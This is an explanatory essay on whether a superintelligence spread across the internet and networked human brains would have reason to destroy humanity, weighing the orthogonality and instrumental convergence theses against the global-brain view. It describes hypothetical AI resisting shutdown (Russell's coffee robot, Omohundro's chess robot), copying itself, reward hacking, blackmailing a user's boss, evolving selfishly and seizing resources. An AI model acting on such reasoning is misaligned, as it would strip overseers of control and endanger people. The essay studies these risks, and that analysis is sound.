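# Would a Superintelligent Computer Spread Across the Internet and Networked Brains Have Any Reason to Destroy Humanity?

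## The machine in question, and what would count as a reason to destroy humanity

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Nobody has built one, but writers on artificial intelligence have argued since the 1960s about what such a system would do with the people who made it, including whether it would have any reason to destroy them. The argument changes when the machine runs across the internet, because there is no single computer to unplug. It changes again when part of the work happens in networked brains, meaning human brains that contribute to a larger system through ordinary devices or implants. Such a machine might be harder to stop than a computer in a locked room, but it might also have more use for people.

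In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but thought Good had left out the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would be no more a tool of people than people are tools of rabbits.

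### Three versions of the machine

Vinge listed four routes by which technology might produce something more intelligent than people:

- Computers might become superhumanly intelligent and, in his word, "awake".
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as one superhuman entity.
- The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman.
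- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that networks and interfaces were a much easier route than AI alone, because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, from scientific creativity to social skills. It could be one computer, a set of networked computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with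 the scientific community. A machine that includes people would therefore not qualify as a superintelligence merely by connecting many clever people.

The most familiar version of the machine is a single AI program copied onto many computers. Bostrom considered something close to it in 1997. He described a plan for a hundred thousand volunteers to install a screen saver through which a central computer could hand out pieces of a calculation, and he suggested that huge brain simulations might one day run over the internet in the same way. As of late 2026, AI companies routinely run many copies of one model side by side, but none is superintelligent. The copies run mostly in data centres full of specialised chips, so "across the internet" describes how people reach the program better than where it runs. Copies of one program start out with the same goals, so it is fairly natural to ask what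 goals the whole machine has.

A population of interacting AI agents is harder to question in that way. An agent here is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Such programs already write software, search the web and run errands online for their users. In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the term "collective superintelligence" for a system composed of smaller intellects. Such a system does best at work that can be split into parallel parts, as the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* explains, and it improves when it gains members or is better organised. But agents from different makers need not share goals, and a population of them could do something that none of its members intends, as drivers on a motorway produce a traffic jam. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagined a stranger case, in which software agents swap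 memories and rewrite their own personalities until the population resembles a "functional soup" more than a society. He suggested telling its members apart by their final values, because bodies and memories would no longer distinguish them, and those values are where one would look for a motive.

In the remaining version, human brains are working parts of a collective intelligence. Vinge saw an early form of this in the internet of his day. He thought computer systems would have broken down under their own complexity if the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, had not helped the people who maintained them. This kind of collaboration needs no surgery, and billions of people now have the equipment for it. It is doubtful that the result counts as an intellect by Bostrom's test. Theorists of the "global brain", who regard people, computers and the links between them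 as one distributed intelligence, are more willing to call it one.

Implants are much rarer. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reported in November 2026 that Neuralink, Musk's implant company, counted "30+ participants". The US Food and Drug Administration had just let the company start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Synchron, an American rival, had tested its first implant in ten volunteers. It then paused enrolment for the second generation because of a fault in a connecting cable, according to the Russian news report *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026). The largest group is in China, where about 120 patients have had an implant for more than a month. The trade page 科技区角 attributes that figure to Hong Bo, chief scientist of the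 Lingang Laboratory, in *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). The three counts use different criteria and dates, but they total roughly 160 people.

In most of these devices, software reads the brain activity that goes with an intended movement and turns it into a command for a cursor or a motorised glove. *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), in the Polish technology magazine CHIP, describes a prototype that is the closest thing so far to a brain joined to an AI. One participant in Neuralink's speech trial sends commands through his implant to the AI agent Grok, which carries out tasks on a computer. Neuralink has published no detailed figures on how reliably this works. The man uses the agent, but his brain does no computing for it. A superintelligence that appeared tomorrow and spared only the brains wired to computers would spare only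 about enough people to fill a few hospital wards. The argument that the machine would be destroying parts of itself therefore has to rest on people with phones and keyboards, whose connection is far looser.

### Goals, and how they relate to intelligence

Whether the machine has a reason to destroy humanity depends on its goals. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. If a woman drives across the country to see her grandchildren, seeing them is a final goal, and filling the tank is an instrumental goal that she would drop if they moved in next door. Bostrom gives the example of filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people with very different aims all do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly any aim.

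A system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. For example, a navigation app designed to find the shortest route may send a lorry down a farm track, when the driver wanted a route that wouldn't damage the lorry. Indifference means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to people. A motorist on a summer night can show the same indifference to insects, killing hundreds on the windscreen without wishing them dead or slowing down to save them.

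Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. If this is right, nothing guarantees that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself that killing is wrong, though many people expect it would. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which an agent can use to pursue any goal. His examples are a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi for ever. He adds that goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values because they are much simpler.

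The thesis has limits that its author states. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose, or that all goals are equally likely to occur.

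One objection is that intelligence brings moral knowledge, which moves whoever has it to act. David Hume's view that belief never motivates action without a desire would answer this objection, but Bostrom does not need Hume to be right. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a machine might lack some faculty that full rationality requires and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. It seems right that such a machine is possible, which leaves the question of how probable it is. Francis Heylighen, the leading theorist of the global brain, still rejects the thesis.

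The thesis does not predict hostility, because if intelligence is compatible with any goal, it is compatible with kindness too. What the machine wants will depend on how it came about. Bostrom names inheritance as one basis for prediction, since a digital mind copied from a human brain might keep some of that person's motives. A machine with living brains as working parts seems even more likely to have human motives. Human motives may not make it safe, however. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human minds would be safer, but he ended up unsure, because millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly. He thought a creature designed from scratch might be gentler than one built around "fang and talon".

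### Motive, ability and side effects

A motive to destroy people can take two forms. Their deaths might be the machine's final goal, as with the vengeful robots of films, or they might be instrumental, a step towards something else. A gardener who puts down slug pellets, for example, has nothing against slugs but wants to protect his lettuces.

Death as a side effect is different, because the plan would still work if the victims survived. The gardener's plan fails if the slugs live, but the motorist gets home whether or not the insects that hit the windshield survive. A machine could therefore destroy humanity without having any reason to, for example by covering farmland with solar panels or using up the fresh water. A reason to spare people would protect them in that case, but proof that the machine bears them no grudge does not show that it has such a reason.

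Being able to destroy humanity is different from having a reason to. A machine might want people dead but have no means of killing them, or it might control every power station on Earth and wish everyone well. Running across the internet makes a machine more capable but doesn't change its goals. Vinge's case against locking up a superintelligence is about ability. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. If he is right, confinement fails, but that doesn't tell us what a superintelligence would do once free.

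A reason to destroy humanity must also be a reason to kill all eight billion people. A machine could have a reason to disable the few thousand people who could switch it off without having a reason to kill everyone else. Anyone who argues that it would cause extinction has to explain why it would keep killing after resistance had stopped.

### Outcomes that the debate runs together

At least five outcomes pass under the heading of what the machine would do to people:

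- Extinction: everyone dies, by design or as a side effect.
- Loss of control with survival: people live on, perhaps comfortably, and no longer decide what happens to the world.
- Captivity: the machine keeps people alive and confines or uses them, as farmers do with cattle.
- Being ignored: the machine pursues its own business and leaves people to theirs, with whatever resources remain.
- Cooperation: people and the machine work together or trade, and both gain.

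Vinge touched on most of this range. He called physical extinction a possibility but suggested it might not be the scariest one, and pointed to how people treat animals. The best outcome he could ask for was that people would become their own successors, and that anyone who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly. He thought the unaltered might even appear to be masters, though they would have lost control.

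An argument against one of these outcomes may not count against the others. A machine that needs human labour has a reason not to kill everyone, but it could still hold people captive. If the machine is indifferent, people may live in peace or starve, depending on what resources it needs and where it gets them. A machine that treats everyone generously may still never give back control.

Writers on this question give three main answers. The first is that the machine would have no motive to harm people, because fear, rivalry and aggression come from biological evolution and a machine need not have them. The second is that people would be obstacles to the machine, because survival and resources help with almost any final goal (a claim called instrumental convergence), and people can threaten its survival and compete for resources. The third is that the machine would keep people, because sustaining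 them takes fewer resources than building and running many robots to do the same work.

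## The view that it would have no motive to harm people

Two independent arguments support this view. The first is that a machine made partly of people would get its goals from them, so it would have none of its own that could conflict with theirs. The second is that intelligence does not give a machine a drive to survive or dominate, whether or not the machine includes people.

### People as parts of the machine

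Heylighen made his plainest case for the global brain in 2000, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*. He wanted the web to work more like a brain, and he and his colleague Johan Bollen had designed a web that learns. When a user visits two pages within a short time, the link between them gets stronger, much as the connection between two neurons does when they fire in close succession. A network like this gets its knowledge from the people who use it. Heylighen made four claims about it that bear on whether it could turn against them.

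He wrote that the network is not an autonomous entity, because it emerges from what everybody knows, does and prefers, and that its goals are therefore humanity's. He compared it to a market. If the public wants less pollution, the network will steer buyers towards cleaner products, and it can serve one person's taste for early jazz and another's for baroque music at the same time. He also claimed that people control the network simply by taking part, so it would cease to exist if they all stopped using it.

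The other two claims are about brains. Heylighen argued that evolution keeps whatever has worked and builds on it, as it did when single cells combined into multicellular organisms. The human brain is the product of many millions of years of trial and error, so he thought throwing it away would be "anti-evolutionary". He also argued that a machine that got rid of people would make itself less intelligent, because "something plus brain will be always greater than just something".

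Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give a more recent version of this view. They think human intelligence was collective long before computers. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding the economic system he helped run. They expect the next large increase in intelligence to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and to look more like the growth of a city than the rise of a single mind. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligences, though they would fail Bostrom's test. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he also said that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people,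 because the systems then lose the feedback that keeps them stable.

If all this is right, it protects people better than any rule the machine's makers could write. But the comparison with a market is not entirely reassuring, because markets can harm people without anyone intending it. A market responds to people who have money to spend, so someone with none can starve beside a full warehouse. Markets also have side effects that hardly anyone wants. Heylighen mentioned booms, busts, inequality and pollution, and he expected the network to need regulation for the same reason. *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (Heylighen, 2013) describes dangers that require no motive, including failures that cascade through a tightly connected world and the loss of human abilities through a passive life.

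The claim that the network would stop if people left it was nearly true in 2000, when most web traffic began with a person at a keyboard. Evans and colleagues describe how AI agents can now copy themselves, hand parts of a task to the copies and combine the results. Such agents could keep a network active after every user had logged off, as long as it had power. People also could not easily leave. Heylighen thought nearly everyone would join because participants would gain such an advantage that the rest would have to follow, and that pressure would also keep them in.

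He distinguished the global brain in the wide sense, which is the whole community of people on the internet, from a narrow sense, which covers only the algorithms that make the web more intelligent. He also made a more important concession, that if people gave those algorithms the ability to improve themselves, they would have to make sure the algorithms did not develop in unwanted ways. That is the ordinary problem of controlling an AI, and people's use of the web does not solve it.

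### What a linked brain would add

Heylighen's formula depends on what a brain would contribute to a machine that already had a great deal of computing power. A brain uses only about 20 watts, but how much computing it does is much harder to estimate. *Artificial Stupidity* reports one estimate of 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, based on the computing that robots need to detect edges in an image. It also gives Bostrom's upper figure of about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, based on the number of synapses, the connections between neurons.

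Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies bought after its release in 2022, does roughly 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second and draws up to 700 watts. A brain does a tenth as much computation as one H100 on the low estimate and a hundred times as much on the high estimate. That is between about 3.5 and 3,500 times as many operations per watt. But a brain needs a body, and a whole person uses about 100 watts, which lowers the range to between 0.7 and 700. These ratios are weak evidence because an operation in a chip and an event at a synapse are not the same thing, but brains may still need much less energy than chips to do the same computation.

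The difficulty with using human brains for computing is getting the results out. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an estimate by Zheng and Meister that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits per second, averaged over activities such as speaking, typing, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cube. Ten bits can single out one possibility among 1,024, so a person makes roughly one choice of that size each second. The senses take in far more. Each eye has about six million cones, the cells that detect colour, and each cone puts out about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits per second. A copy-typist's brain reduces this input to the few bits that determine the next keystrokes.

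If the estimate is correct, the combined output of eight billion people is 80 gigabits per second, which a single 100-gigabit cable in a data centre could carry. Other estimates are higher, but not by enough to make much difference. *The restless brain* puts the bandwidth of conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less, so humanity would need at most eight cables.

Implants might not get round this limit. They can bypass the fingers, but Zheng and Meister's figure covers thought as well as movement, so a person with a faster connection might still have little more to send. The technology for linking brains also had far to come in 2014, when researchers sent the word "hola" from a person in India to another in France, as *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* describes. This took 140 bits, because they encoded the four letters in 20 bits and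 sent the message seven times to guard against errors. To use the rest of a brain's capacity, a machine would have to run its own calculations on the neurons, which nobody knows how to do. If it could, it would need the tissue but might have no use for the person.

Human judgement would be valuable to the machine if it improved on what the machine would have done alone, even if it supplied only a few bits of information. A jury's verdict, for example, is a single bit, and people go to considerable trouble to obtain it.

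### Human and machine against the machine alone

Chess once looked like good evidence for Heylighen's formula. A year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov began to promote matches in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. They were good at knowing which program to trust in which position. But chess programs kept improving, and a human partner now adds very little. Klainerman (2026) is sceptical about much of what people claim for AI, but accepts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the program AlphaZero vastly surpasses its creators at chess.

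The broadest evidence from other tasks is a little old. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measurements from 106 experiments dating from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It did worse than the better of the two on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and performed better at creating things, such as text and images.

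Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with a newer system. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Nobody had taught the doctors how to use the model, so training might have raised their scores, but the result still counts against the idea that adding a brain always helps.

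People still add something to open-ended work. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, cites early results by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open research questions, even with plenty of computing power. Klainerman argues that mathematics depends on inventing concepts, which he does not think present systems can do, and that human thought draws on the experience of having a body. He was writing a month after OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. He doesn't deny that many of the new machine proofs are correct, but he argues that finding proofs is only part of mathematics.

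That may describe today's systems well, but a superintelligence would presumably be better than people at inventing concepts too. If it still needed human insight, then either it would not be a superintelligence or people would still be better than it in some field. The most plausible such field is people's knowledge of themselves, such as what they want and how their lives are going.

Heylighen's formula is true only if the machine can ignore the brain's unhelpful advice without using any time, effort or resources. In that case, adding the brain can't make the machine worse off. But listening to the brain takes time, and sorting good advice from bad takes skill. Keeping the brain alive also takes resources that the machine could use for more computers.

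### Kept, altered or replaced

Evolution does keep old parts, but they do not always fare well. The cells of animals and plants most likely began as a union between a bacterium and another microbe, each able to live and reproduce on its own. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. They have lasted well over a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and cannot live outside a cell. This is typical of what biologists call major transitions. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* quotes an early account of these transitions, which says that things that could reproduce independently before one can reproduce only as parts of a larger unit after it. If human brains followed this precedent, the species would survive, but its situation would be closer to captivity than to cooperation.

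Evolution also removes parts that are no longer useful enough to maintain. Fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes, although evolution had tested eyes as thoroughly as anything in nature. Heylighen himself expected the future to belong to descendants who would perfect, expand and modify the brain. In the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ, he described a software agent that learns its owner's way of thinking and continues after the owner dies, as a sort of immortal ghost. He meant this as a promise of immortality, but a machine that had such agents would have less need of their owners.

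The institutions in which people and AI agents would work together offer only limited protection. Evans and colleagues compare them to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They take this as a reason to build good institutions for AI agents, but it also means that a court could replace its judge with a machine and keep working. In an essay on Edge, a website where scientists and writers answer a yearly question, one writer argues that intelligent machines would draw on people's unique contributions rather than destroy humanity, because intelligence grows with every connection. But a few lines later he predicts that the human contribution will "gradually fade".

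Even a machine that needed brains indefinitely would not need all of them. The best reason to keep many is variety. Heylighen relied on this argument, since a network in which everyone made the same choices would be no smarter than one person. But the benefit of each additional person falls quickly. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate what share of humanity holds some opinion to within about one percentage point. Preserving rare skills and small languages would take more people, perhaps millions more, but it is hard to see why it would take eight billion. A reason to keep the best mathematicians, or a representative sample of the species, is not a reason to feed everyone else. Whether the machine would need people for physical work is a separate question, and probably a stronger basis for expecting it to spare them.

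### Intelligence without a drive to survive

The other argument is that intelligence does not by itself create a wish to dominate, whether or not people are useful to the machine. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. Like Bostrom, they treated intelligence as a means to an agent's goals and not as the source of them. Horns, similarly, can help an animal dominate its rivals without creating the wish to do so. They argued that people find it natural to link intelligence with domination because our ancestors were often violent primates, among whom clever individuals used their intelligence to gain status and have more offspring.

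Zador and LeCun asked what people would believe about intelligence and dominance if they had evolved from another intelligent animal. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. All these animals are intelligent, which suggested to Zador and LeCun that testosterone has more to do with dominance than intelligence does. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants. AI systems have not evolved this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

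This is a good answer to the claim that a clever machine must crave power, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought it missed the point. In the Facebook exchange that followed, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1 and there is a probability *p* that a person will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee. The robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone. It can expect the full 1 if it presses a button that disables the person, provided that pressing the button doesn't reduce its reward. It will therefore press the button however small *p* is, without any hatred or instinct for survival.

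Zador replied that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. LeCun said that only very stupid engineers would give a powerful machine such an objective with no safeguards, and compared the idea to building a car without brakes. Both replies can be included in the same calculation. If *q* is the chance that the attack gets the robot stopped, and *h* is a penalty for harming people built into its objective, then pressing the button is worth 1 − *q* − *h*. The robot attacks only if *p* is greater than *q* + *h*. In Russell's example, *q* and *h* are both zero. Zador thinks *q* is large, and LeCun would make *h* large.

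By this stage it was clear that a machine without instincts could have a motive to harm someone, and the disagreement was about whether people would be strong enough to deter it or careful enough to remove the motive. Zador's answer gets weaker as the machine gets more capable. LeCun's depends on engineers choosing the right penalty, and Russell pointed out that Facebook had already had to stop maximising clicks because it was the wrong objective. LeCun saw the same episode as proof that companies correct their mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not.

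TurnTrout complains in *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that everyone in the debate asked the wrong question. Showing that a harmful machine is possible, or that a harmless one is, settles little. They should have asked how likely it is that seeking power would be the best strategy for the kinds of goals a machine might have, or that training would teach it to seek power. That criticism seems fair, and Heylighen tries to show in a recent paper that the probability is tiny.

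### Heylighen's argument from the origin of values

Heylighen starts with living things. A thirsty animal goes looking for water, while a river that is running dry does not, because an organism has to keep rebuilding itself from the food and energy it takes in and dies if it stops. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. Something that can die in this way needs to tell what helps it from what harms it, and Heylighen thinks all values began with that need.

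Natural selection then refined them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it is poisoned. Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls bitterness a "vicarious selector" because it eliminates bad choices in place of death. People have an enormous number of such selectors, from pain and hunger to a sense of fairness. These often conflict, and no single measure of value ranks above them. Because organisms also had to compete for food and mates, selection made them selfish and, in social species, eager for status.

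A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, has no comparable history. It produces answers for people but does not produce itself. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the power. Developers keep the models that users find helpful, which favours servility over dominance. Heylighen worries that these models flatter people who have delusions and make the delusions worse, which he considers a much more realistic danger than robot rulers.

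Heylighen argues that a language model gets its sense of right and wrong from learning to predict the next words in billions of human documents, and then from people who rate its answers. Because it picks words that are likely in human writing, it would often complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with "morally wrong" and almost never with "a type of motor sport". Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything into paperclips, including people. In Heylighen's view, a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes this a plausible next step.

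Finally, he argues that a machine obsessed with one goal could not work, because no computer could finish examining everything that might get in its way. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns. That gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences to examine, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possible versions. The real world is harder still, because there is no limit to what might happen next. To eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, the machine would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how its solutions interact, since replacing wood with metal stops termites but brings rust.

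Intelligent beings cope by ignoring nearly everything, and Heylighen thinks their values determine what they ignore. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis. He thinks that knowledge and values are inseparable in a working mind, and that a language model is intelligent partly because it has absorbed human values. Zador and LeCun also concluded that a superintelligent computer would have no motive to harm people, but they started from nearly the opposite premise, that intelligence can serve any goal.

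Two of Heylighen's steps are somewhat in tension. He says that a model has no wish for power because it never had to compete for food or mates, but he also says that it picks up human values from text, although it never had to live in a society either. If a model can learn kindness from text, it could presumably learn ambition and the fear of death too. Heylighen thinks authors mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable. That is true of advice and textbooks, but libraries are also full of histories of conquest and novels about murder. He calls the values a model learns "acquired preferences" to distinguish them from an organism's inherent values. This distinction may well matter for whether the model can suffer, but it matters less for whether the model is dangerous, because acquired preferences can also guide action.

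### Agents that learn from long tasks

Heylighen's picture fits a chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one. Many newer systems are agents that work on a task for hours, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A developer may, for example, give an agent a faulty program and let it take several hundred actions. If the program then passes its tests, training makes all of the agent's choices more likely. The agent still starts from human text, but the reward depends on whether its choices work, even if they differ from what a decent person would have written.

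Long tasks contain obstacles, such as a missing password or a budget that is about to run out. Attempts that get past these obstacles earn the reward more often than attempts that end there, so training favours getting past them. An agent could learn persistence this way without anyone intending it and without having anything like hunger. Evans and colleagues describe a harmless example of such unintended learning. When developers reward models only for correct answers, the models begin to produce reasoning in which several voices argue, although nobody trained them to do that.

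Heylighen knows that this kind of training can go wrong. He discusses reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that earns the reward without doing what its designer wanted. He also imagines an agent that tries to save its user's job by digging up material to blackmail the boss. His remedy is guardrails, meaning training that teaches the system to refuse such steps, and he expects them to become more reliable. They may, but that wouldn't show that the system has no motive to harm people. In his example, the agent has an instrumental goal that would harm someone, and the guardrails have to stop it.

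None of this shows that an agent that learns to get around a missing password will also learn to fight for its existence, let alone kill for it. It may learn a narrow habit that never appears outside software. Only experiments on agents can show how far such habits spread. The argument from evolution cannot rule out such learning, because reinforcement learning is also a process of selection, as Heylighen points out, and what it selects depends on what people reward.

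### Plans that are good enough

A simpler difficulty with the argument about uncomputable searches is that a machine can pursue a goal effectively without searching every possibility. In chess, no machine has examined all 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, and none ever will. AlphaZero has a single goal, to win, and it learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. It estimates which moves are promising and ignores the rest. It would beat any human even though it has never found the perfect game.

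In mathematics, for example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement in formal logic, whether it has a proof. As Klainerman explains, machines can still find proofs of particular statements, and AI speeds up the search by suggesting promising steps.

A machine that wanted people out of the way would likewise need only a good enough plan, not a list of every possible obstacle, and it could deal with problems such as termites later. People drove the great auk and the passenger pigeon to extinction without making such a list, and they have planned wars and massacres while holding the many inconsistent values that Heylighen describes. He might answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, whereas in the real world a machine can work out what is relevant only if it has values. But a machine could know what matters to people without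 caring about it, as a fraudster does when he works out what his victims value.

Heylighen's point counts against one version of the danger, in which a machine works out the single best way to reach its goal and that way involves killing everyone. A real machine would have to act on guesses, and a war against eight billion people could fail in many ways. That risk, much like the risk of retaliation that Zador raises, gives a cautious machine a reason to prefer something less drastic, at least while people can fight back.

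### If AI systems began to evolve

Heylighen's argument and the 2019 article's both rely on the fact that AI has not been through natural selection, which could change. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competition may weaken safety measures and leave the most selfish designs with the most influence. On this account, selfish designs could gain that influence by spreading, even if nobody wanted them.

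Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend their earlier warning about "evolvable AI", systems that copy themselves with variations that their copies inherit. They had distinguished between people choosing which systems to copy, as a breeder chooses dogs, and systems competing in an open environment, where the best at spreading win. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thinks they overstate how close it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for when a group of agents has become capable of evolving, since regulators currently have no agreed way to tell.

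Heylighen accepts the danger too. He writes that if agents had to compete to make copies of themselves, they might come to want electricity for their own purposes and take it from people, so he advises against giving them the ability to replicate. That advice is hard to apply to a program that can spread across the internet, because such a program can already copy itself. If the copies varied, those better at holding on to computers and power would become more common.

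## The view that people would be a threat, an obstacle or raw material

Even without natural selection, a machine might hold on to computers and power because it worked out that it needed them. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems would try to protect their goals from modification, keep themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, and thought they would appear in systems of any design unless explicitly counteracted. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's opening example, a robot that plays chess. It has the same reason as Russell's coffee robot to stop people from switching it off, though hardly anyone would expect harm from it. Omohundro thought that without special precautions it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's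 safety.

Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He wrote that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one, because an agent can usually do more for its future plans if it still exists. Keeping its present goals is another. A machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips can predict that there will be fewer of them if someone changes its goal to making staples. Acquiring matter, space and usable energy is a third. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains that a machine could turn these into hardware, backups and protection whatever its final goal.

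Bostrom allowed for exceptions. For example, a machine might give itself the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify the change, because nobody would make a deal with it otherwise.

The thesis is alarming because people can threaten a machine's survival and already use much of what it might want. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* quotes Bostrom's 2014 conclusion that even a machine that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. In Bostrom's view, people might be threats and are certainly physical resources. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it could use for something else.

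### From indifference to human deaths

A machine indifferent to people might kill them because they threatened it or to take the resources they need to survive. It might also make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product of its industry.

People could threaten a superintelligence by switching it off, changing its goals or building a second one. Those who expect extinction emphasize the last of these threats. Unaided people may be unable to defeat a superintelligence, but if they have built one, they can build another, which might want the same resources for something else. Those who expect extinction think killing people would be easier than protecting every factory and power station from a rival whose abilities nobody knows in advance.

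People's bodies contain little energy compared with what the Sun supplies. Burning every living thing on Earth would release about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, roughly what sunlight delivers to the ground in three days. Burning the bodies of all eight billion people would release about as much as a minute of sunlight. The usual reply is that a completely indifferent machine could use both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as living matter gave back more energy than it took to collect. Even a small head start might matter to a machine with the goal of spreading through space, because the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach the longer it waits.

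Land is a more serious matter, because people would starve if a machine took over the farms and pasture that cover more than a third of the world's land. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a more extreme case, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In it, a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

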